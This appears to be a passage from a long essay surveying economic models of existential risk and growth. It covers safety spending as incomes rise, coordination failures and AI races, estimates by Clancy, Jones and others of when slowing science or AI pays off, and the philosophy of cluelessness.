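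Viscusi and Masterman (2017) put the elasticity at 0.5 to 0.7 in the United States and about 1 elsewhere. Costa and Kahn (2004), who followed American wages for dangerous work from 1940 to 1980, found 1.5 to 1.7. Their method suits the question better, because they followed one country as it grew richer instead of comparing richer and poorer people at about the same time. But their study covers only four decades, and attitudes to safety may have changed for reasons other than rising income.

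Economists also estimate gamma directly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Robert Hall (1988) and Raj Chetty (2006) for a value above 1. Hall found that people barely change their saving when interest rates change, which implies a gamma of 5 or more, but Chetty inferred gamma from how wages and wealth affect working hours and got an average of about 1. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2008) compared income with reported life satisfaction and got about 1.26.

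Health spending seems to support the wealth effect. Hall and Jones (2007) pointed out that it rose from about 5% of the American economy in 1950 to 15% in 2000, and argued that this was a sensible response to higher incomes, because a third car adds little to a richer person's enjoyment while an extra year of life adds as much as the year before it. They projected that the optimal share would probably pass 30% by the middle of this century. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that higher prices don't explain all of the increase, because people also appear to use more health care.

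Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2013) used changes in oil prices to estimate how income affected hospital spending in oil-producing parts of the American South. They found that a 1% rise in income increased hospital spending by about 0.7%. Income can raise the share spent on health only if health spending grows faster than income. New treatments and wider insurance may explain more of the historical increase in that share than income does. The US share was about 17% in 2010 and only about 18% in 2024, although Americans had grown considerably richer.

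| Evidence | Estimate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma from saving (Hall) | 5 or more | 1 |
| Gamma from working hours (Chetty) | About 1 | 1 |
| Gamma from life satisfaction (Layard and colleagues) | About 1.26 | 1 |
| Value of life, United States (Viscusi and Masterman) | 0.5 to 0.7 | 1.25 |
| Value of life, other countries (Viscusi and Masterman) | About 1 | 1.25 |
| Value of life, United States over time (Costa and Kahn) | 1.5 to 1.7 | 1.25 |
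| Health spending (Acemoglu and colleagues) | About 0.7 | 1 |

All of these estimates imply that richer people buy more safety. In some, the increase is large enough for the optimistic result, but several fall short of the threshold.

Safety rules have also become stricter. The United States set up federal agencies for workplace, road and environmental safety around 1970, and deaths at work fell from 37 per 100,000 workers in 1933 to 4 in 1997. Better machines and a move away from mining and farming account for part of the fall in deaths. But the workers who benefited from these rules could vote for them, which people in other countries and future generations cannot do.

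### Pollution as a test

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard formula closely resembles one that the economist Nancy Stokey used for pollution in 1998, so the history of pollution is a natural test of it. Grossman and Krueger (1995) found that most of the air and water pollutants they studied began to fall before a country's income per person reached $8,000 in 1985 dollars. US emissions of the six most common air pollutants have fallen by more than three quarters since 1970, while economic output has grown to several times its 1970 level.

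David Stern (2004) argued that the statistical evidence for a general curve was weak. In his account, emissions tend to rise with income, while cleaner methods reduce them over time in rich and poor countries alike. Emissions rise in fast-growing countries because growth adds to them faster than cleaner methods cut them, and they fall in rich countries because growth there is slower. If existential risk works the same way, slower growth could help, because the improvement would come from time rather than wealth.

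Carbon dioxide is a closer parallel to existential risk than smog, because its harm is global and mostly comes later. World emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 6 billion tonnes in 1950 to over 37 billion in 2024. Emissions have fallen in many rich countries, and by about half in Britain since 1990, but the world total is not yet falling.

Governments can sometimes solve a global problem. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to cut production of ozone-destroying chemicals. Substitutes were fairly cheap, and American officials estimated that the United States would gain far more than it spent even if it acted alone. Few measures against existential risk are likely to be so cheap. Tracking asteroids is an exception, and no company or army loses anything by it. In a lecture that the Australian Treasury published, Andrew Leigh lists better detection among the reasons that the danger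 from asteroids has fallen.

### Who pays for everyone's survival

Leigh gives five reasons why societies underinvest in preventing extinction. First, protection is a public good, since a country that prevents a global pandemic also protects countries that paid nothing. Second, most of the people who would benefit are not yet born, so they can't vote, bargain or pay. Third, companies earn more from a powerful new technology than from a safeguard that helps their rivals as much as themselves. Fourth, nobody knows the size of the risk. About one house in 300 catches fire each year, which helps a town decide how many firefighters to hire, but there is no such record for extinction. Fifth, politicians get little credit for preventing disasters.

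Greater wealth does not remove any of these obstacles. A richer country will pay more to protect itself, but it may still ignore the benefit to everyone else. To see how much this matters, suppose equally large countries replace the single planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. Each causes an equal share of the hazard and counts only the harm to its own people. The figures below are rough because they leave out changes in how much future each country has to protect.

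| Number of countries | Delay before safety spending starts | Peak hazard per year | Chance of long-run survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the planner) | None | 0.18% | 65% |
| 2 | 23 years | 0.28% | 49% |
| 5 | 54 years | 0.52% | 26% |
| 10 | 77 years | 0.82% | 11% |

The hazard still rises and then falls in every row, because each country eventually becomes rich enough to protect itself. But when ten countries act separately, the chance of survival is about a sixth of what it is under the planner.

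### How far spending falls short

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. That was about one dollar in every 850,000 of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort that matters for their model. It omits the consumption people give up because regulations forbid something dangerous, and much of the spending that also protects against smaller disasters, such as ordinary disease surveillance. They add that the share of potential consumption sacrificed for existential safety must have risen over the long run, since three centuries ago hardly anyone imagined that humanity could destroy itself.

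Those are good reasons to distrust Ord's figure, but even a generous correction would leave a large shortfall. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a programme that would cost $400 billion over a decade, or $40 billion a year. If true spending were a hundred times Ord's figure, it would still be only a quarter of that annual cost.

They argue that even the cost-benefit standards governments already apply to roads and medicines justify spending much more. They estimate that the programme would cut the decade's existential risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. For about 340 million Americans, that is 340,000 expected deaths prevented. At $10 million each, close to the figure American agencies use, the benefit is $3.4 trillion. That is more than eight times the programme's cost, even if the United States paid for all of it and counted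 no benefits to foreigners or future generations.

By the same arithmetic, a rich country with only 40 million people would break even if it paid the entire bill. So the temptation to let other countries pay can't fully explain why the United States spends so little. Uncertainty about the risk and the weak political rewards for prevention probably matter too, and neither goes away as a country grows richer.

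Shulman and Thornley avoid arguing from the value of future generations. That argument would justify reducing existential risk even at extreme cost to people alive now, and they think democratic governments can't act on it. Their case depends on how much protection the money would buy. If the programme were less than an eighth as effective as they estimate, the United States would lose by paying for it alone.

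More money can also fail to buy safety in time. Gan calculates that, in his main scenario, an AI laboratory could stay within limits on both monthly risk and delay only if safety research were at least 57% as productive as he assumes. Growiec and Prettner warn in *The Economics of p(doom)* that an AI's values might become fixed before people recognise the danger, in which case society might never take the safety measures it could have afforded.

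### Rivalry at any level of wealth

The thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* quotes Carl Shulman's objection to the growth models, which goes beyond underinvestment. He argues that a planner who weighed consumption against danger for the whole world would never build a nuclear weapon, would have learned enough from SARS to stop Covid-19 early, and would spend far more on renewable energy research. The world did none of these things, and Shulman thinks conflict and failed bargaining explain much of the difference between the planner's choices and the world's.

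The spread of nuclear weapons fits his view that countries arm themselves out of fear, however rich they are. North Korea and Pakistan have them, while Japan, Germany and Switzerland, which are far richer, do not. A country's enemies and allies seem to predict much better than its income whether it has a bomb. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024, or 27,000 times Ord's figure for existential safety.

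Short-sightedness might still do more harm than rivalry. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if it valued foreigners' lives as much as its own citizens', it would count about 25 times as many lives. Counting all future generations could increase the number by far more. But concern for the distant future can also intensify a race, because someone who thinks the winner will decide humanity's religion or politics for thousands of years has a stronger reason to win.

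A made-up example shows how a race differs from a planner's choice. Two countries are developing a powerful technology, and each can be careful or race. Sharing the technology is worth 100 to each country, getting ahead is worth 130, falling behind is worth 40, and a catastrophe is worth 0. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if both are careful, 10% if one races and 20% if both do. Each cell gives the expected value for country A and then for country B.

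| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 98, 98 | 36, 117 |
| A races | 117, 36 | 80, 80 |

A planner would make both countries careful, for a total of 196. But A does better by racing whether B is careful (117 against 98) or races (80 against 36). B faces the same choice, so both race, and each ends up with 80 and ten times the risk. Multiplying every value by ten, as a crude picture of greater wealth, would not change their decisions.

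The wealth effect could end the race if the prize is extra consumption. When both countries are already very rich, getting ahead might be worth only 105 and falling behind 90. Racing against a careful rival then gives 94.5, compared with 98 for being careful, and racing against a racing rival gives 80, compared with 81 for being careful, so both countries choose to be careful. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model. It finds that if racing raises consumption, the competitors eventually grow rich enough to stop, but the result is still often worse than a planner would achieve.

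Wealth does much less to make countries careful if falling behind means conquest. Suppose getting ahead is worth 105 but falling behind is still worth 40. Each country then prefers to be careful if the other is, but races if it expects the other to race. Trust and inspections could keep both careful, whereas in the original example each would have broken any agreement that carried no penalty. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* likewise argues that the AI race does not have payoffs like those in the table, which make a game a prisoner's dilemma, and invites readers to enter their own estimates of the risk.

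The same essay reports a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans thought that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Americans seem to want more caution than they are getting, so a lack of wealth may not be the obstacle. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Ordinary investment theory predicts that they would wait when so much is uncertain. Tan's explanation is that each is trying to move before the other does.

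Companies can face the same pressure. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all race even though each expects achieving artificial general intelligence to leave it worse off. The effect of firms' wealth on the risk also reverses at that number, so whether extra wealth makes AI safer depends on how many firms are competing.

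### How severe and lasting the failure must be

A policy failure can greatly reduce the chance of survival without making slower growth safer. In the rough calculation, ten countries that ignore one another's losses have an 11% chance of survival. If technology moved twice as fast, they would spend half as long at each level of danger, and their chance would rise to about 33%. This kind of permanent underinvestment in safety lowers the chance of survival at every speed and, if anything, strengthens the case for growth.

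If rivalry is so fierce that the hazard never falls, slower growth might postpone catastrophe but would not give humanity a long future.

Slower growth can improve the chance of long-run survival only if the failure depends on calendar time or on speed itself. For example, governments might always respond a fixed number of years late, though they would have to be about forty years late before growth below 2% became safer. Or the failure might be due to end by a certain date, however fast technology moves, because two hostile governments will leave office or because diplomats need twenty years to build an inspection system. Delay then lets people meet the more dangerous technologies under better policy.

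Suppose the hazard is proportional to the level of technology, and that bad policy multiplies it by m for T years. People can grow at the usual rate, g, throughout, or at half that rate until policy improves. The slower path is safer only if:

m > 1 / (1 − exp(−gT/2))

The slower world reaches less dangerous technology during the bad years, but afterwards it has to cross the stretch it missed.

| Length of the failure | Hazard must rise at least, with 2% growth | Hazard must rise at least, with 20% growth |
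|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 10 years | 10.5 times | 1.6 times |
| 30 years | 3.9 times | 1.05 times |

At ordinary growth rates, a decade of bad policy would have to make the world more than ten times as dangerous for halving growth to be worthwhile. A failure as long as the Cold War, about 44 years, would have to make it nearly three times as dangerous. That is possible, since ten countries acting separately would have about six times the planner's hazard at the same level of technology, once the planner was well into buying safety. But for slower growth to be worthwhile, the countries would also have to stop acting separately without any help from growth, and the wealth effect might help them to stop.

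If AI raised growth to 20% a year, a much milder policy failure would justify halving that pace. A decade of policy that made the world 60% more dangerous would be enough, provided governments used the decade to improve.

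## Estimates of what slowing would cost and save

Halving growth for a decade would leave people poorer, and probably less healthy, whatever its effect on humanity's chances of survival. Several economists have tried to estimate how much risk a slowdown would have to remove to justify those losses. Their answers differ enormously, mostly because they make different assumptions about a few things, such as the value of life and of the future.

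### A year without science

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) compared a world in which science continues with one in which it stops for a year and then resumes. Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worried that progress in biology would let small groups design viruses deadlier than any natural one. He assumed that they would be able to do so from about 2038, and that a year's pause would delay this by a year.

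The pause would lower people's incomes and shorten their lives. Technology raises incomes by 1% a year, and Clancy estimates that science is responsible for a quarter of that, so losing a year of science would make everyone 0.25% poorer in every later year. World life expectancy has been rising by about four months a year, and he attributes 56% of that to science, so each person would also lose about ten weeks of life. These losses would start only after 74 years, because new science takes about 20 years to become technology and another 54 to reach the average person, whereas a new virus could spread around the world in weeks.

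To combine income and health, Clancy treats a healthy year of life as worth the same as 1% more income for 200 people for a year. Although he doesn't think future people matter less, he discounts later wellbeing by 2% a year, his estimate of the yearly chance that something, most likely AI, changes the world so much that past trends stop being a guide.

In Clancy's rough calculation, a parent cares about a child and a grandchild. The lost income is worth about 0.125% of a person's lifetime wellbeing and the lost weeks of life about 0.26%, or 0.39% together. Only the grandchild is born late enough to gain from a year of science, but both face an extra year of dangerous viruses. Science therefore breaks even if that year carries about a 0.2% chance of death, half of 0.39%. In Clancy's preferred model, which treats health more realistically, the break-even risk is 0.13%. That is roughly equivalent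 to Covid-19 killing the same share of the world's people every year as it did in 2021.

### Superforecasters and biosecurity experts

Clancy estimated the size of the danger from a forecasting tournament in which 170 people spent dozens of hours arguing about existential risks. Half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and half were specialists. He converted the final answers of up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts into yearly risks.

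| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 of an engineered pandemic that kills over 1% of people | 4% | 10% |
| Extra yearly chance of death once the danger begins | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Extra yearly chance of extinction | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Good done by a dollar of science, if extinction is impossible | 68 | 48 |
| Value of the future above which a pause is better | 19,000 years | 95 years |

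The fourth row compares a dollar spent on science with a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. The dollar spent on science does far more good under either forecast, and even the death rate the experts forecast is less than a third of the break-even rate. If engineered viruses could kill many people but never end humanity, the case for a pause would fail.

Extinction also destroys everything that would have come afterwards. Clancy can't forecast what that future is worth, so he calculates how valuable it must be for a pause to become the better choice. He measures its value in years of wellbeing for everyone now alive. On the experts' figures, the future must be worth more than about 95 such years, which most people would accept. On the superforecasters' figures, it must be worth about 19,000.

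His results imply that a year of science is worth about 11 days of present world wellbeing, or 8 on the experts' forecasts. That year does net harm if the extinction risk from one extra year of danger, multiplied by the value of the future, exceeds this benefit. If the future is worth 1,000 years of present wellbeing, the critical risk is about 1 in 33,000. If it is worth a million years, the critical risk is about 1 in 33 million, and even the superforecasters' estimate is about fifty times higher than that. The forecasters' disagreement therefore hardly matters to someone who values the future at a million years, though it matters a great deal to someone who values it at a few thousand.

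The discount rate has the same effect. If life after the present era goes on much as it does now, with incomes growing by 1% a year, a pause is better under the experts' forecasts for anyone who discounts that future by less than 1.4% a year. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, the discount rate must be below about 0.05%.

Clancy sides with the superforecasters. Tournament members who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower risks. Among superforecasters, the top fifth put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.4% and the bottom fifth at 7%. People who worried most about AI also gave much higher odds of catastrophe from asteroids and volcanoes, which suggests general pessimism. In a 2014 study, experts' middle estimates implied 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022 by the groups they considered, but there was apparently only one. This is weak evidence about extinction,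 because someone can be good at guessing colleagues' opinions and still be wrong about viruses, and one attack when 2.75 were expected could easily be luck.

### Does a pause shorten the danger?

In Clancy's main model, science starts the dangerous period but does nothing to end it. Each year there is a 2% chance that some other change in the world ends the period, so it lasts 50 years on average. Starting it a year earlier adds about 2% to humanity's exposure. A year of science would make up for this if it cut the yearly extinction risk by 2%. Clancy guesses that it would cut the risk by 0.26%, based on how fast science reduces ordinary mortality.

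Science might do better against a new threat that frightened everyone. After May 2020, roughly 5% of new academic papers were about Covid-19, and researchers started more clinical trials than the expected death toll would have predicted. The biosecurity experts also expected the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic to fall after 2050, from about 0.4% to 0.13%, even without transformative AI. A pause saves nothing if science brings forward the end of the danger as much as its beginning, or if biologists have already published what an attacker needs.

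Clancy gives the experts a 25% chance of being right. If they are, he sees a 50% chance that a pause could still delay the danger and a 50% chance that faster science would fail to shorten it. Multiplying the three gives about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He declines to multiply this by the stakes because he distrusts models so far from experience. He recommends funding faster science and protection against catastrophe as separate projects.

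### How much risk is 10% growth worth?

Clancy left AI out because companies, not universities, drive its progress. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how long people should use an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g, say 10% a year, but has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. His earlier model of research as Russian roulette has the same logic. After T years, expected wellbeing is proportional to:

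exp(−δT) × u(c), where c = c₀ × exp(gT)

The first part is the chance of survival, and u(c) is wellbeing, as in the earlier model. A little more time with the AI raises consumption by g per year and puts everything at risk at a rate of δ per year. People should stop when the two balance:

δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c)

Here u′(c) is the wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives:

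u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the United States, Jones puts it at about six, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the right side is 10. People should therefore use the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

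How long this takes depends on gamma. If gamma is 1, which economists call logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and the value of life relative to consumption rises very slowly. It reaches ten from six only when people are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. If gamma is 2, people stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer, with a 4% risk of extinction over that time. If gamma is 1.5, the same formula gives eight years and a risk of 8%.

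With a yearly risk of 2%, the right side is only five. Life is already worth more than that, so people should never switch the AI on, whichever of these values gamma takes. But when gamma is 1, the result is sensitive to the assumed value of life. If a year of life were worth four times consumption, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume, people would use the AI for ten years and accept an 18% chance of extinction.

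### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second model, Jones supposes that people face all of the risk at the moment they adopt the AI. If they refuse it, consumption still grows by 2% a year and they face no risk of extinction. The table shows the largest chance of extinction they should accept. Jones did not report a result for a gamma of 1.5, so that row is calculated from his formula.

| Gamma | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
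|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 26% |

When gamma is well above 1, even infinite consumption isn't worth much risk, because Americans are already fairly near the ceiling on yearly wellbeing. Longer lives add years instead of making each year richer, so the ceiling doesn't limit their value. Without discounting, a 50% chance of living 200 years is as good as living 100 years for certain.

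That comparison suits a person's decision about their own life better than a decision about humanity. Jones counts a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and he acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse. Greater concern for future generations, expressed as a lower discount rate, can make the planner more or less cautious. If gamma is 2 and the AI would make consumption infinite, cutting the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%. But if the AI would also halve the death rate, the same cut raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%.

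This happens because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so longer lives mean more people alive at any time, and the planner values that larger population. If the Earth could support only a fixed number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births, and most of this gain would disappear.

### The price of a one-year delay

Jones's planner chooses between using the AI now and never using it. Waiting a year is a much smaller sacrifice, and his second model can also be used to estimate its size. With gamma at 1.5, a one-year delay reduces wellbeing by about as much as a 0.3-percentage-point increase in the chance of extinction. If the AI would also halve the death rate, the equivalent increase is about 0.75 points. With gamma at 1 and no change in the death rate, it is about 0.7 points.

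A one-year delay would be worthwhile if safety research during that year removed more risk than this. McAleese's guess of one percentage point a year would be enough in each of these cases. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until its risk stops falling. TomHoulden (2024), an online extension of Jones's paper, modelled how long to pause. The original code could miss the best answer. In a corrected version released in August 2025, some pause is best for certain input values.

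### Paying for safety instead

People could also spend more on making AI safe without slowing it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, draws a comparison with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in reduced economic activity while trying to avoid the disease. He argues that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile if AI is at least as dangerous.

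The comparison is only suggestive. Jones points out that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. Covid-19 was also a visible danger, and people knew that staying at home would help, but nobody knows how much AI safety a given sum would buy.

In his main argument, he values each life at $10 million, as Shulman and Thornley do. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over ten or twenty years, that sum would justify giving up 5% to 10% of income each year, if the money removed the whole risk.

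Jones's model also allows for spending that reduces risk less effectively. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. This case assumes that gamma is 2 and gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

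| Change to the main case | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. That share depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it isn't the probability that spending is not worthwhile. Spending stops being worthwhile if the initial risk is 0.1%, or if money is only a fifth as effective as in the main case. The simulations show that the effectiveness of spending matters as much as the size of the danger.

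In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Even 1% of American GDP would be more than $310 billion a year. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has surely risen since, but it would have to be thousands of times higher to reach Jones's figure. Jones suggests governments could raise some of the money by taxing the chips AI companies use.

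### When risk mounts with consumption

Growiec and Prettner reach much more cautious conclusions in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They compare a world that grows at 1.75% a year under human control with one in which AI takes over the economy and growth rises to perhaps 30%. With gamma at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, their planner accepts the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction were certain to come eventually, the planner would accept the AI only if extinction were at least 196 years away.

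They also consider dangers that build up as the economy expands, such as pollution, new weapons or people's loss of purpose in an automated world. In one version, the hazard rate is:

hazard = ε × log(consumption)

The number ε measures how strongly consumption adds to the danger. At 30% growth, the logarithm of consumption rises by a constant amount each year, so the hazard does too. The hazard rises more slowly than consumption, but it never stops rising, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Nobody spends money on safety in this scenario because the AI's goals are already fixed. With gamma at 1.5 or 2, the planner rejects the AI unless ε is almost zero.

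In another version, the hazard rises only to a ceiling. The planner tolerates a ceiling of about 0.009% a year, or 1 in 11,000, when gamma is 1.5, and 1.65%, nearly two hundred times as high, when gamma is 1.

Much of this caution comes from how Growiec and Prettner measure consumption. In their formula, wellbeing is zero when consumption is 1, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. With gamma at 1.5, this puts people so close to the maximum possible wellbeing that they have almost nothing to gain from growth. A year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, whereas Jones uses six. Using Jones's figure in the same calculation raises the highest acceptable one-time risk from 0.28% to about 16%, and the highest acceptable constant yearly hazard from 0.009% to about 0.5%.

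The same choice of units affects the scenario with a ceiling. At today's consumption, the hazard is already at about 90% of its maximum on the day the AI takes over, so it barely rises afterwards. Growiec and Prettner's very low limits on acceptable risk depend on these numbers, unlike their general point that a danger nobody controls can eventually cancel the benefits of growth.

They also ask what people should pay to make the AI safe. With gamma at 1, avoiding a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. At 30% growth, consuming an eighth as much is the same as reaching each level of consumption about seven years late, so the planner would accept a delay of that length in exchange for complete safety. Jones's spending figures are much lower, partly because he starts with a 1% risk and assumes that money can remove only part of it.

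### Is standing still safe?

The estimates are hard to compare because they were made to answer different questions. The last row of the table adds the growth model in which richer societies spend more on safety.

| Study | What people slow or give up | Whose welfare counts | Discount rate | Is stagnation safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clancy | All science, for one year | Present and future people | 2%, for uncertainty about the future | Largely: engineered viruses can't cause extinction until science advances |
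| Jones, on growth and AI | Advanced AI, permanently | Present and future people | 2%, after births and deaths | Yes |
| Jones, on spending | Consumption, for ten years | People alive now | 1% | Not considered: AI arrives anyway |
| Growiec and Prettner | AI that could take over | Humanity, whatever its size | 0.2% to 5%, mainly 3% | Yes, in the main results |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | All technology | Present and future people | 2% | No |

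Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to static models "where stagnation is perfectly safe", and their objection applies to most of these estimates. In such a model, refusing a new technology always maximises the chance of survival, and the only losses are in income and health. But if existing technology is dangerous, refusing also delays the defences and the wealth that could reduce that danger.

Suppose, in Jones's second model, that the world without AI has a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes, and that a successful AI would remove that risk. With gamma at 1.5 and 10% growth, the largest acceptable risk from the AI rises from 10% to 15%. For a planner who discounts the future by only 0.1% a year, it rises from about 2% to 52%. The criticism is therefore strongest for people who care most about the distant future, who would otherwise be the most cautious.

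Those figures count the end of the 0.1% risk as a benefit of AI, though people might have ended it without AI. If AI leaves that risk unchanged, the patient planner accepts a risk of only about 3%. Growiec and Prettner similarly point out that a background risk AI doesn't change works like a slightly higher discount rate. They add that AI could make other dangers worse, for instance by designing pathogens. They think the risk from uncontrolled AI is far greater than any background risk it could remove.

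The criticism also applies to Clancy's pause. According to the biosecurity experts' forecasts, a year without science would avoid a 0.023% chance of extinction. But if nuclear weapons and other existing technology already pose a 0.1% yearly risk, and new science would eventually end that risk, the pause would add a year of it. The added risk would be about four times the risk avoided. If a treaty ended the nuclear danger on a date that didn't depend on science, however, the pause would add no nuclear risk.

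## How to decide when the sign of the effect is unknown

All these estimates depend on a model of how growth affects danger, and people who use different models can disagree about whether growth helps at all. Suppose a government could bring all technology forward by ten years. In the simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, that raises humanity's chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Now suppose that in a rival model, where safeguards improve only with the calendar, the same leap lowers that chance by 2 points (an invented figure). If p is the probability that the optimistic model is right, the expected change in points is:

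0.7 × p − 2 × (1 − p) = 2.7 × p − 2

The leap raises the expected chance of survival only if p is above 2/2.7, or about 74%. Someone who puts p at 70% thinks the optimistic model is more than twice as likely as its rival, but should still expect the leap to lower the chance of survival by 0.11 percentage points. If the evidence allows p to be anywhere from 50% to 90%, the expected change ranges from −0.65 to +0.43 points, and the evidence does not settle whether the leap is a good idea.

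### Why the range is so wide

Nobody can estimate the risk of human extinction by counting how often it has happened, as people usually do with other dangers. The world has had nuclear weapons for about eighty years. Its chance of surviving that long was 92% if the yearly risk was 0.1%, and 45% if it was 1%, so survival favours the lower figure by only about two to one. Even that comparison is shaky, because nobody would be here to make it if the catastrophe had happened. A better estimate of the risk still wouldn't show how growth affects it. Learning that from experience would require comparing many worlds that had grown at different speeds.

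The models also differ in structure, including whether danger comes from existing weapons or new inventions and whether safeguards depend on wealth or on the passage of time. Measuring one number more accurately therefore won't reconcile them. All of them may also leave out something important. In the lecture that the Australian Treasury published, Leigh points out that a century ago nobody worried about nuclear weapons, bioterrorism or rogue superintelligence.

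The effects of growth on survival also take centuries to play out, far longer than anyone has shown they can forecast. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2020) reports that experts' political and economic forecasts are sometimes little better than chance, and that forecasts become less accurate over longer periods. In the best-known study, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, accuracy fell towards chance within about five years, though Tarsney notes that it stayed significantly above chance. He knows of no collection of forecasts for more than a century ahead.

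Economists distinguish this kind of ignorance from ordinary risk, in which people know the odds, as an insurer roughly does for house fires. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, the evidence doesn't justify any precise probability. People can still have enough information to decide what to do. If their credence (degree of belief) in the optimistic model could be anywhere from 80% to 95%, the leap has a positive expected effect at every value in that range. They are clueless when the range includes the break-even point, as the range from 50% to 90% does.

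### Simple and complex cluelessness

Almost any act has consequences that nobody can foresee. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This slightly delays other people's journeys, which changes who meets whom and which children they conceive. Everything those children and their descendants do then follows partly from that act.

She argues that we can't dismiss the problem by assuming that the effects die away or reliably cancel out. They don't die away because the number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation. They don't reliably cancel out because, if an act has 10,000 independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the total good and the total bad typically differ by about 80 times the size of one effect. The unforeseeable consequences therefore almost certainly outweigh the benefit to the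 old lady.

Greaves thinks this "simple" cluelessness isn't a problem for making decisions. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The two possibilities cancel out in expected value, even though the actual effects won't.

The philosopher James Lenman objected that such reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which tells people to treat possibilities as equally likely when no evidence favours any of them. The principle can produce contradictions. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, the principle seems to give a probability of one half that the cover is red, since it is either red or not. But if you list ten possible colours, it gives one tenth. Greaves replies that this shows only that the principle needs limits. Medical researchers rely on something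 like it when they assume, before a trial, that they have no reason to favour one result.

Growth raises a harder problem, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness. It arises when there are reasons to think that one option has systematically better long-run effects, reasons to think that the other does, and no clear way to weigh them. Growth is such a case because it shortens the time people spend with dangerous technologies and may pay for safety, but may also bring new dangers before people are ready. Greaves and Tarsney give an example of such a danger involving AI. If AI is safer when the governments and companies that develop it have better values, and those values improve over time, growth that brings AI sooner could be harmful. The arguments for and against growth aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

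*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), a short reply to Greaves, argues that her distinction between two kinds of cluelessness fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. But even if the border between the two kinds is blurred, they differ in practice. More research can't reveal which pedestrian will have a dictator among her descendants, but it might reveal whether safeguards keep up with growth.

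### From malaria nets to extinction

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) shows that the problem readily arises in decisions that seem unrelated to growth. He compares donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, with donating to Make-A-Wish, which arranges treats for seriously ill children. All else equal, saving a child's life is obviously better than giving a child a day as a superhero.

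Bed nets save lives, but they also change the size of the population, though studies differ on how much parents respond by having fewer children. They may also speed up economic growth by making children healthier. A larger population probably invents more and puts more strain on the environment. All of this changes the chance of extinction slightly, and nobody knows in which direction. If the future could contain an enormous number of people, a change as small as a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could matter more than the lives the nets save.

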